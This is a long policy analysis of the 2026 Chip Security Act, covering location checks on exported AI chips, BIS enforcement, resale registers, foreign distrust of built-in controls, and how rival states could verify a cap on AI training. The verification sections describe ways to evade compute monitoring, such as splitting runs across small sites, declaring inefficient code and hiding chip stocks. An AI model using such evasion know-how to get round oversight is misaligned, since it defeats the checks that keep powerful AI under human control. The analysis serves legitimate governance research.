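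By July the Senate's managers planned to add the Act to the new defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the package (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

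That had worked the year before, but in November a scandal at Nvidia changed the politics. US officials allege that Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, is a Chinese spy. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, which was an Nvidia customer, helped divert AI technology to China, which Megaspeed denies. Alice Huang had also had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), Reuters judged on 10 November that the allegations had made the three chip measures more likely to pass. At hearings in early December, members of both parties asked Jensen Huang whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, agreed to the three bills shortly before chairing one of the hearings, and they went into the final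 text.

The scandal probably saved the Act from the fate of the GAIN AI Act, but it cannot be the only reason, because the Senate was already planning in July to include the Act. By then the bill had also lost its most threatening parts. Nvidia also had a location tool on the market, which made it harder to argue that nobody could build one. Nobody knows how much each of these contributed.

The AI Overwatch Act would make tracking chips more important if both bills passed, because Chinese companies will pay smugglers more for Blackwell chips they can't buy legally.

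Congress also faced a deadline, because any bill that has not passed when the two-year session ends in early January 2027 has to start again. The chip measures were attached to a defense bill that had unrelated difficulties. Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, reports that the House passed its first version in July by only 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines.

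### Who would do the checking

The defence bill would give BIS new duties but no money for them, because Congress decides spending in separate bills. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need about ten more employees under the committee's version, each costing $240,000 a year, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The staff would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for exporters who lack a licence and write reports for Congress.

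Nothing on that list involves running landmark servers, keeping a register of chips or visiting data centres. The budget office evidently expects companies to do most of the checking, which is why its figure is so far below the $100 million a year in the earlier example of a more elaborate system. BIS staff would still have to read the results. In the invented example of a country with 100,000 chips, 2,980 were silent. At that rate, exports of 4.3 million chips a year would produce about 128,000 silent chips, or roughly 50 per working day for each of the ten employees. Many would be in the same few buildings, and one telephone call might explain a thousand of them, but ten people could not investigate the rest properly.

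The estimate is also easy to misuse in arguments about the Act's cost to industry. The budget office puts the cost of the Act's mandates on companies below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate, but it counts only the cost of answering Commerce's requests for information. Exporters of advanced chips already need licences, and the office doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates, so the estimate excludes the cost of the location checks and any lost sales.

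BIS would start work with uncertain funding. In December, House leaders published a spending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), that would extend temporary funding for much of the government until 19 March 2027. It contains some full-year budgets, including those for Congress and veterans' programmes, but none for the Commerce Department. Temporary funding normally keeps an agency at about the previous year's level. If the Act took effect on 31 December, BIS would be more than a third of the way through its first 210 days before it knew its budget for the year.

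The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the $191 million it received in 2025. That is still only a little over half of 1 per cent of the $81 billion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which covers the departments of Commerce and Justice, NASA and several other agencies. Congress could easily find the money, so if it passes the Act and then refuses to pay for the staff, it will be because members did not want to.

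### The register and resale

CSET recommended a central register of chips. Every version of the Act allows Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and current user but doesn't require it to. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

The power to build a register has grown, however. Under the 2025 bill, Commerce could demand information only from holders of export licences or similar permissions, so it could have lost track of a chip at the first owner that needed no such permission. The June text lets Commerce question anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, guarding or exporting a chip that is going abroad. Commerce could therefore trace the full chain of ownership if it chose to.

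American export controls follow the product, so they cover resale abroad. If a company in Malaysia sells its chips to a company in Thailand, the sale is a re-export and may need US government permission, even though no American takes part. Enforcing this is difficult in practice. A reseller that goes out of business or never answers letters leaves a gap in the register, and BIS can't send American police to Malaysia. It can refuse to approve further sales to that reseller, which deters firms that plan to stay in business but not a shell company set up for one shipment. Nvidia has more influence over such firms than BIS does in some ways, since it can withhold repairs and software, but it would need a reason to do so.

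### The November 2026 rule

BIS tightened the controls without waiting for Congress. Its November 2026 interim rule uses the agency's existing powers to require licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries. An interim rule takes effect before officials have dealt with public comments. The reports that BIS requires from exempt companies might become the start of a register.

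BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. It could require a location check from any Malaysian buyer now, and could have done so in 2024, when IAPS proposed the method. Legal power has therefore not been the main obstacle to tracking exported chips. The agency has lacked staff and, for much of the time, instructions from above. The Act would supply instructions and a deadline.

A statute would also be harder to undo than an administration's rule, because only Congress can repeal it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that required licences for AI chips across most of the world, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A chipmaker that expects the next administration to drop a requirement has little reason to design for it. The waiver and the optional clauses in the June text would still give a future administration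 some freedom to drop requirements.

The rule will add to the work the Act creates. The budget office made its estimate in May, six months before BIS began requiring applications for five more countries. Officials who process those applications will not be free to follow up on silent chips.

### Chips that never leave the country

None of this affects chips in the United States. American export law covers goods that leave the country, goods that move between or within foreign countries, and some kinds of help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes and armed forces. It can apply inside the United States when somebody shares controlled technology, such as a chip design, with a foreign citizen. But a company that buys 100,000 chips from Nvidia and trains a model with them in Texas has exported nothing and needs no licence. The June text rules out a reading that would apply its requirements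 to chips in the United States.

This exemption also weakens the Act as a measure against smuggling. A smuggler could use an American front company to buy chips that have no mechanism and are not in a register of exports, and then ship them to China. Officials would not notice that the chips failed to respond to checks, because nobody would have expected a response. If Nvidia put the same firmware on every chip it sells, the chips would be able to respond, but their American owners would have no duty to allow it. Officials would still have to rely on customs inspections and informers.

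The exemption is decisive for safety rules because the companies that train the largest American models own or rent most of their chips in the United States, and no reading of export law would let BIS cap their training runs. The closest the federal government has come to supervising them was Executive Order 14110, which required reports of very large training runs. The Biden administration based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Even if a future president revived the reports, the power to collect information would not let the government force a chip to stop running.

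Congress would have to create that power, as it has for other machines. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to operate a nuclear reactor without a federal licence. The Clean Air Act requires manufacturers to put pollution controls on new cars and forbids people to disable them. A law on AI chips could combine the two approaches. It would have to require the mechanism in chips sold at home as well as abroad, forbid anyone to remove it, and give an agency the power to decide what the chips may do. That agency would need staff who understand AI training, and BIS was never set up to provide that expertise.

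A law giving an agency control over AI chips would have to do so explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic and political significance, and control over the chips of the world's largest companies would surely qualify. Inspections might also require warrants, because the Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need one if an owner refuses to let them in. Neither problem looks insurmountable, since Congress could write the authority clearly and either provide for warrants or make access a condition of the licence and expect a court challenge. A licence that automatically stops a company's chips would face a further objection, because the company could lose millions of dollars before a judge heard its side. A law could reduce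 that risk by requiring notice and a quick appeal before the regulator withholds a renewal.

Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a 2027 bill on licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. It would regulate how chips are used, which the Chip Security Act avoids. Both could be law at once, because the Act's clause on kill switches limits only how people may interpret that Act and would not stop Congress from passing a stronger one.

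The most important choice in Foster's bill will be which chips need a licence. If only exported chips need one, the licences would do more to prevent smuggling, and American companies would have little reason to object on their own account, though their foreign customers would have many. If chips in the United States need licences too, the bill could become the legal basis for a cap on training. Foster would then be asking for votes against some of the richest companies in the country instead of against smugglers, and the 42–0 vote does not indicate how many he would get.

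Either version would depend on the register that the Chip Security Act leaves optional. Each offline licence applies to a single chip, so the issuer has to know which chips exist and who is entitled to run them. If the Commerce Department started keeping those records in 2027 for location checks, a licensing system could use them for exported chips. The only records missing would be those for chips that stay in the United States.

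## Whether foreign buyers and rival states would accept such chips

Congress can require a mechanism in every AI chip that leaves the United States, but it can't make foreign customers buy the chips, and their governments can ban the purchases. The main difficulty is trust. A buyer can't see everything a chip does, so a function that lets the US government check or stop the chip may look like a backdoor. The buyer has to take the seller's word that the function does only what its documentation describes, and that no later update will change it.

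### China's complaint about the H20

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal their users' locations or be disabled remotely. The Trump administration had lifted its restriction on H20 sales weeks earlier.

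Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have them. He did not object to optional software that the customer controls, such as a tool for finding a lost phone. Nvidia has since required some foreign cloud providers to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence.

The regulator seems to have published no evidence of a backdoor, and Beijing had another reason to discourage purchases, because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about the H20's security, but it shows that a government can turn against a chip because of a function that American politicians are only discussing. Nvidia would face suspicion even if it refused to build location checks. A legal requirement to build them would still make its position harder, because it could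 no longer say that its chips have no tracking and would have to convince customers that the tracking only checks location.

Beijing's response to the 2026 bills was broader. Chow quotes Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who objected to "inserting negative content about China" into the defence bill and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. He was responding to three measures, two of which restrict what China can buy. Beijing would presumably oppose those two even if buyers could inspect every part of an American chip.

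The Chip Security Act also does not depend heavily on China's consent, because it is mainly meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Consent matters more for chips that Washington allows Nvidia to sell there, such as the H200. A location check on an H200 in Shanghai would confirm only that the chip was where it should be, and would be too imprecise to show whether a bank or an army laboratory was using it. US officials would gain little from checking these chips, and Beijing would have its strongest reason to object. The Act's June 2026 text would let the Commerce Department avoid this dispute by setting different requirements for different regions.

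Buyers in other countries matter more. CSIS compares their position with that of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worry about American control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also influenced them, so it is hard to tell how much the software mattered. An air force keeps a fighter for decades and might need it in a war that Washington opposes, whereas a cloud company replaces its chips after a few years. A government buying chips for its own ministries would be closer to the air force's position.

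### Security, foreign control and surveillance at home

Critics have three different worries about built-in controls, and an answer to one may do nothing for the others.

Some warn, CSIS reports, that "calling home" gives attackers a new route for surveillance or sabotage. Engineers could avoid much of this risk in location checks, because the chip doesn't need its own internet connection. The owner's server could pass the landmark's challenge to the chip, return the signature and block all other traffic.

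The owner might still fear that the chip was hiding data in its signatures, which are typically about 64 bytes long. If 100,000 chips each sent one signature a day, leaking a 2-terabyte model would take more than 800 years. But a single signature could hold a 32-byte encryption key. Designers could prevent this with a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each challenge, which leaves no room for hidden data.

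Open designs would also help. If Nvidia published the source code that answers the challenges, a buyer could compile it and confirm that the result matched the firmware on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends open, heavily scrutinised designs for the security hardware too. However, a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it.

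Anyone who runs Nvidia's signed firmware already depends on Nvidia not to misuse it, and a location check adds little to this dependence. A licence adds much more, because a fault or a stolen key could disable working chips.

If a buyer fears that Washington would use the controls as a weapon in a trade dispute, the best response is to limit what the controls can do. Better security would not help, because Washington would be using the controls as designed. The operator of the landmark servers could, for example, tell BIS only whether a chip had passed its location check. BIS would then know only that the chip was somewhere in Malaysia, which would give the government little to abuse.

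The usual reply for licences is joint control of the keys, but whom this protects depends on how many signatures a licence needs. If Washington and the buyer's government must both sign, Washington can still stop the chips by refusing, whereas it can't stop them alone if either signature is enough. If any two of five governments could issue a licence, an abusive shutdown would be difficult, but two governments helping each other cheat could keep their chips running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Washington might accept this in a treaty, but it has less reason to accept it for exports, because the buyer's government could protect the customers American officials most distrust. It might make an exception for a government that was trying to stop smuggling.

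The remaining worry is about the chip owner's own government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. Officials who could see what every large data centre was computing would learn a great deal about the companies that used them, and those who issued licences could withhold them from a political opponent's business. The paper proposes checking only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt a university group with 50 chips, and using methods that confirm compliance without revealing the work.

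This reply is less convincing because a legislature can remove limits it has set. If every chip contained the mechanism, a later government could change the law and extend the checks to small users with a software update. A foreign government that shared control of the keys could refuse to approve the update, but few legislators would give one that much say over computing at home. The permanent exemptions that FlexHEG's designers suggested would protect small users but could create permanent loopholes. Location checks on exported chips raise almost none of these problems.

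### Access to chips in exchange for checks

A country that dislikes the checks may still accept them to get chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its regulation of AI developers. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civil nuclear power to countries that accept inspections. Belfield would begin with a register of numbered chips, then add random audits, and only later require functions on the chips themselves.

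The suppliers would have a strong bargaining position. By Belfield's count, each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A country with no chip industry would find it hard to refuse such chips. China would find it easier, because it makes its own chips and American restrictions have given it a reason to make more. Belfield thinks building these institutions could take decades.

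### Verifying an agreement without new chips

Rival states might be able to check each other's compliance with AI agreements without accepting a new kind of chip. Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many such agreements without speculative technological advances. They assume unfavourable conditions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.

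But the agreements that states could verify today mostly involve sharing things or working together.

| Agreement | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Verifiable, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Verifiable | Verifiable |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | Not verifiable | Perhaps verifiable |
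| Regulate computation in data centres | Not verifiable | Verifiable |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A cap on training limits computation in data centres, so this assessment implies that rivals could not verify one now but could after about five years of work.

Harack and colleagues would use the security features some chips already have, but they see serious difficulties in adding new ones. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to cooperate, and each side would have to prove to the other that its new function had no secret purpose. They are more optimistic about separate devices, such as equipment attached to the network between chips. These devices don't need the fastest circuits, so an older factory could make them while both governments watched. They suggest that engineers might design, build and install some of them within months, but say nobody yet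 knows how much a large network-monitoring system would cost or how long it would take to install.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification: security features on the chips, network taps that intercept the data chips exchange, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each is eventually meant to be good enough to verify compliance without the others. If three layers each had a 60 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would have a 94 per cent chance of exposing it. In practice, failures may well be related, because a state that used a secret site and a few loyal employees might evade taps, sensors and whistleblowers together.

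The two studies differ about how much to rely on people. Harack and colleagues think evidence from personnel is too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, though they would use it alongside other methods. In the first few years, states may have little choice but to rely on it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

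### A cap on training agreed by two rivals

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country may train a model with more than 10^27 operations. An H100 can do about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so a run at the limit would take about 80,000 H100s for a year, or 160,000 for six months.

Let C be the cap, N the number of H100-equivalents in a country, r the operations each performs per second and T the period in seconds. The share of the country's computing time that could go unexplained without leaving room for a violation is

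f = C / (N·r·T)

If China had 2 million H100-equivalents, it could leave at most 4 per cent of their time over a year unaccounted for. The United States could leave at most 0.8 per cent if it had 10 million. These stocks are invented round numbers, but whatever the real numbers are, the country with more chips has to keep more exact accounts. The permitted gap halves over two years, because a developer can save its progress and continue the same run later. A cap of 10^26 operations would make the gap ten times smaller.

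Each government would need to establish four things about the other:

- how many AI chips it has and where they are
- that its data centres did the work they declared
- that the declared work accounts for nearly all the chips' capacity
- that it has no hidden stock of chips.

Inspectors could start counting chips at once if they were let in, and leave cameras to make sure none were removed. But the United States would have trouble checking whether China's first declaration was complete. Epoch AI's highest and lowest estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 16 runs at the cap in a single year. Location checks on exports could therefore help a later treaty, because fewer chips would disappear before the first count.

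Satellites could not reliably find secret data centres. At one site, 80,000 H100s and their cooling would draw around 110 megawatts and be hard to miss. Split across 100 sites, they would draw about 1.1 megawatts per site and look like many ordinary data centres. For similar reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres.

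To check declared work, Harack and colleagues propose a system that would operate roughly as follows:

1. A device on the network between the chips computes a short fingerprint of the data passing through. This fingerprint, called a cryptographic commitment, doesn't reveal the data, but nobody can later produce different data that matches it.
2. The developer declares what the chips were doing.
3. The developer supplies the real data for some of the work to a neutral data centre, which both governments have helped to build and secure.
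4. Computers there compare the data with the fingerprints, run agreed tests and release only the results.

The neutral data centre could also rerun a random sample of the declared work to check whether the answers match. Data centres that only run finished models could avoid most of these checks if their chips were grouped into small pods with slow outside links. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128-chip pods whose outside links could carry text but not training updates. Inspectors could confirm this setup by examining the cables and equipment, without seeing any code.

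It would be harder to show that the declared work used nearly all of the chips' capacity. A power meter shows that chips were busy, but a developer could declare an inefficient program, secretly run a faster version of it, and use the time saved for prohibited training. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently the declared program should run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating this efficiency as an open research problem. An estimate wrong by 5 per cent would be too inaccurate for either country in the example.

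Neither China nor the United States would accept equipment that could send out data its owner hadn't seen. The United States, for example, would not let Huawei put a monitoring device inside the network of a leading American AI company, where it might copy a model. China would also not let the United States add a function to its chips that only an American company could update, and certainly not an off-switch.

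An acceptable device would have to be simple enough for both sides to understand, and the host would have to be able to read every message before it left the building. Each government could also take apart a random sample of the devices the other had built. After installation, the devices would need seals and cameras, because the host could tamper with them.

The neutral data centre may be the hardest part to accept, because both countries would send it data from their most valuable models and a successful spy could steal from both at once. Harack and colleagues call for more research on how to build one that states could trust with that data.

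Both governments would also want to delay the checks until the work was less secret. But if each used all its chips, China could complete a prohibited run in about two weeks and the United States in about three days. Cameras, power meters and network devices would therefore have to give some immediate warning.

The agreement depends on each government letting the other's inspectors and jointly made equipment into its most sensitive data centres. New chips could make this cheaper and less intrusive, but they aren't necessary.

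### Who is asking for verification

So far, the two governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026, President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Such a channel relies on each government to report honestly. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). At home, he signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies that relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

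Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They named no means of verification, in hardware or otherwise.

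Their suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

A chip that counted operations could not enforce such a limit, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can have different scores. An outside body would have to test the model on text that was not in its training data, and make sure the company had not substituted a weaker model. The existing prototype for testing a model without revealing its weights could help.

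Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that perplexity also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, says companies could adopt the idea individually. If each company also did its own measuring, its competitors would have to trust its results.

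The missing details are only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't want outside checks, since a first proposal doesn't have to settle how they would work. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", so it has a reason to want checks that show whether its competitors are doing the same. But the proposal contains no deadline and no specification for engineers to build to, and nobody has promised to buy what they build.

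Anthropic's chief executive has been more specific about verification, but he wants people rather than chips to do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have, and describes this as the key step in making commitments verifiable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Evaluators can start without waiting for new hardware, and they can ask why a company did something as well as what it did.

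They also face secrecy, even in a company that has invited them in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on evidence it couldn't share.

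That may satisfy readers who trust METR. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American organisation's verdict on evidence it could not see, and the same would be true of the US government and a Chinese organisation. Jointly built devices and a neutral data centre would be most useful between these two governments, but also hardest to negotiate. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, so American negotiators would be asking China to open its data centres while refusing to sell it the best chips.

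## What evidence would show which obstacle is the main one

Nvidia still doesn't require location checks on most of the chips it sells abroad. The checks may be too easy to fake, customers may object to them, BIS may be unable to handle the reports, or the company may be waiting for Congress to order them. Because all four explanations fit, the lack of a requirement doesn't show which obstacle is the main one. The main obstacle is the one whose removal alone would do most to bring the mechanism into use. Evidence is useful if it is likely when a particular obstacle is the main one and unlikely otherwise.

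| Obstacle | What to expect if it is the main one | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Well-funded prototypes fail open testing, and so do the repaired versions | A production chip withstands a year of paid attacks, or the threat of a law quickly leads to working products |
| Economic | Working designs stay unused until somebody pays for them or penalties rise | Companies adopt the mechanism without any reward, or refuse it even when fully compensated |
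| Regulatory | A mandate becomes law, but deadlines slip because the agency lacks staff or data | The agency meets its deadlines, or has the staff and data and still issues no rule |
| Political | Support shifts after a scandal or an election while the technology stays the same | Legislators order the mechanism and pay for its enforcement, but it still doesn't come into use |

Some events fit more than one row. A scandal can change legislators' votes and also raise the penalties a company expects, so if the company then changes its policy, the reason may be economic, political or both. The main obstacle can also differ between mechanisms, because a location check could pass every test while an off-switch failed.

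How far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

new odds = old odds × P(E | the mechanism cannot work) / P(E | it can)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that a mechanism cannot work. A trade association that dislikes the mechanism might call it infeasible 90 per cent of the time if it couldn't work and 70 per cent of the time if it could. The association's statement would then raise the odds to about 1.3 to 1, or a probability of 56 per cent. Suppose instead that well-funded attackers defeat the mechanism in a public contest, which might happen 80 per cent of the time if it couldn't work and 5 per cent of the time if it could. That would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. These percentages are invented for illustration. Most of the public argument about feasibility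 consists of statements like the association's, which are weak evidence because opponents would probably make them whether or not the mechanism could work.

### What the chip industry and Bill Foster said

The Semiconductor Industry Association published its objection to the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He is largely right that they are untested, since nobody has tried location checks on a large number of smuggled chips. "Potentially infeasible" is a much weaker claim than "infeasible", and he could defend it even if the checks later worked.

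Neuffer then warned that costly, unproven features could reduce foreign trust in American chips. This economic objection would remain even if engineers proved that the mechanism worked. The association's members would have to pay for the mechanisms and might lose customers. An engineering objection helps them because it gives legislators a reason to wait, though it may still be correct.

By contrast, Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes his admission that "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, so the account is one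 lawmaker's recollection of private conversations.

Foster also gains from the story. He co-sponsored the Act and plans a stricter bill, and his account makes the industry's public position look insincere. But he has designed chips himself, so he is less likely than most legislators to have misunderstood an engineer.

If Nvidia's representatives did say this, it is better evidence than the association's statement, because a company rarely benefits from telling a legislator that an unwelcome rule would be easy to follow. They may still have had reason to exaggerate, such as wanting to stay on good terms with Foster. Nvidia's silence is weak evidence either way, because the company may not have wanted a public argument with a congressman.

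It is also unclear what Nvidia was supposed to have agreed to. The association and Foster could both be right, because the association was objecting to mechanisms on the chip, while inspections or company statements could satisfy the Act without any new technology.

Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He did not mention the Act or call location checks infeasible. These omissions slightly favour Foster's account, although a chief executive apologising for a scandal had good reason to avoid arguing about legislation.

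The committee could ask Nvidia to state in writing which of the Act's methods it could use, on which chips and by what date. A false answer could have legal consequences, so the reply would be much better evidence than either statement so far.

*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that GeoComply, which specialises in verifying locations, signed a letter backing the Act. GeoComply might win business if the Act passed, so its support is no better as evidence about feasibility than the chipmakers' opposition.

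### What Nvidia did on 30 November

A company's actions are usually better evidence than its statements, because acting takes more commitment. Nvidia's expanded compliance programme includes location checks through its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and supports efforts in Congress to write the new remote-access rules into law. A chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board.

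The announcement came one day before Huang was due to begin answering questions in Congress. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the programme is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia had already offered the same tool to customers for almost a year, so, judging by the public record, the politics had changed far more than the technology.

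This fits the table's prediction for politics as the main obstacle to location reporting by lawful customers. Nvidia may instead have acted because its engineers had grown more confident in the tool after a year's experience with it, or because BIS had issued its own new rule that month. But Nvidia could have acted for either reason at any time, and it chose the day before the hearings.

Nvidia announced the tool seven months after the Chip Security Act first came before Congress. A product announced so soon after a threat of legislation is evidence against a technical obstacle. But Nvidia also promotes the tool as a way to monitor the health of GPUs, so it might have built it without the bill. The timing is also evidence only that Nvidia can locate the chips of customers who cooperate.

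Nvidia's public position on smuggling also changed. In 2025 it was still playing the problem down, but at the December hearing Huang told senators that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). There was more evidence of smuggling by then, but denying it had also become riskier for Nvidia. One Republican senator, Pete Ricketts, called for the committee to subpoena members of Nvidia's board.

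The same pattern had appeared on a smaller scale in March. After the Super Micro indictment, the House select committee on China called the case a "wake-up call" and recommended passing the Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, about three weeks after the industry association had called the bill's mechanisms potentially infeasible. The committee might have approved it without the indictment, because the bill already had sponsors in both parties.

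Nvidia's actions after the attention fades will be more informative. If it sets a start date, reports how many neoclouds have complied and stops supplying those that refuse, the scandal probably removed a real obstacle. If it has done none of this by mid-2027, the announcement was probably meant mainly for the hearings.

Some evidence supports the economic explanation. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. The tool is free, but such a company has no reward for using it. Rudometkin is only one executive describing what he would do, but BIS could easily test whether others would do the same by offering faster licence decisions to buyers who accept location checks. If more than half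 of the eligible buyers signed up within six months, the lack of a reward would look like the main obstacle for these companies.

### What the expert ratings measure

Several groups have rated how close the mechanisms are to being ready. Their ratings seem to conflict, partly because the groups assumed different adversaries and answered different questions.

| Source | Who rated the mechanisms, and how | Adversary | Example of a rating |
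|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Two researchers, using published work and discussions with experts | A well-resourced state | Less than two years to design and test one version of FlexHEG |
| Ansari | One academic, using published work | No single adversary; discusses companies, non-state groups and states separately | Meters that count operations still need research |
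| CSET | Three researchers, using four criteria and a cost simulation | Mainly smugglers | Timed pings and visits in person are feasible |

CSET rates location checks more favourably than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does, which says that remote location checks would probably need better chip security to prevent tampering. This difference is to be expected and isn't evidence against either paper, because a state can extract a chip's key more easily than a smuggler can.

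Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four classes. A "currently deployable" mechanism already exists as a working system or functional prototype. A "near-term" one needs more engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. When published sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

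Ansari's ratings are therefore partly evidence, since anyone can check whether a prototype exists. But a mechanism can lack a prototype because engineers failed to build one or because nobody paid them to try, and it falls into the same class on Ansari's scale either way. So although the rating for meters is good evidence that they aren't ready, it is very weak evidence of whether the reason is engineering or a lack of funding.

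Other obstacles can also lower a rating that is meant to be technical. Ansari rates identity checks on cloud customers as near-term, although a single cloud provider could carry them out with little technical difficulty. The hard part is getting providers to cooperate, so that a customer rejected by one can't divide its work among several others. A regulator who read only the rating might pay for unnecessary engineering.

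In two cases Ansari avoids this kind of confusion by rating each use separately. Ansari rates software that recognises AI training as deployable in a cooperative data centre, but only near-term if the operator disguises the work. Power meters are rated deployable for spotting a large cluster of chips, and near-term for showing that the cluster is training AI. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would cause a false alarm.

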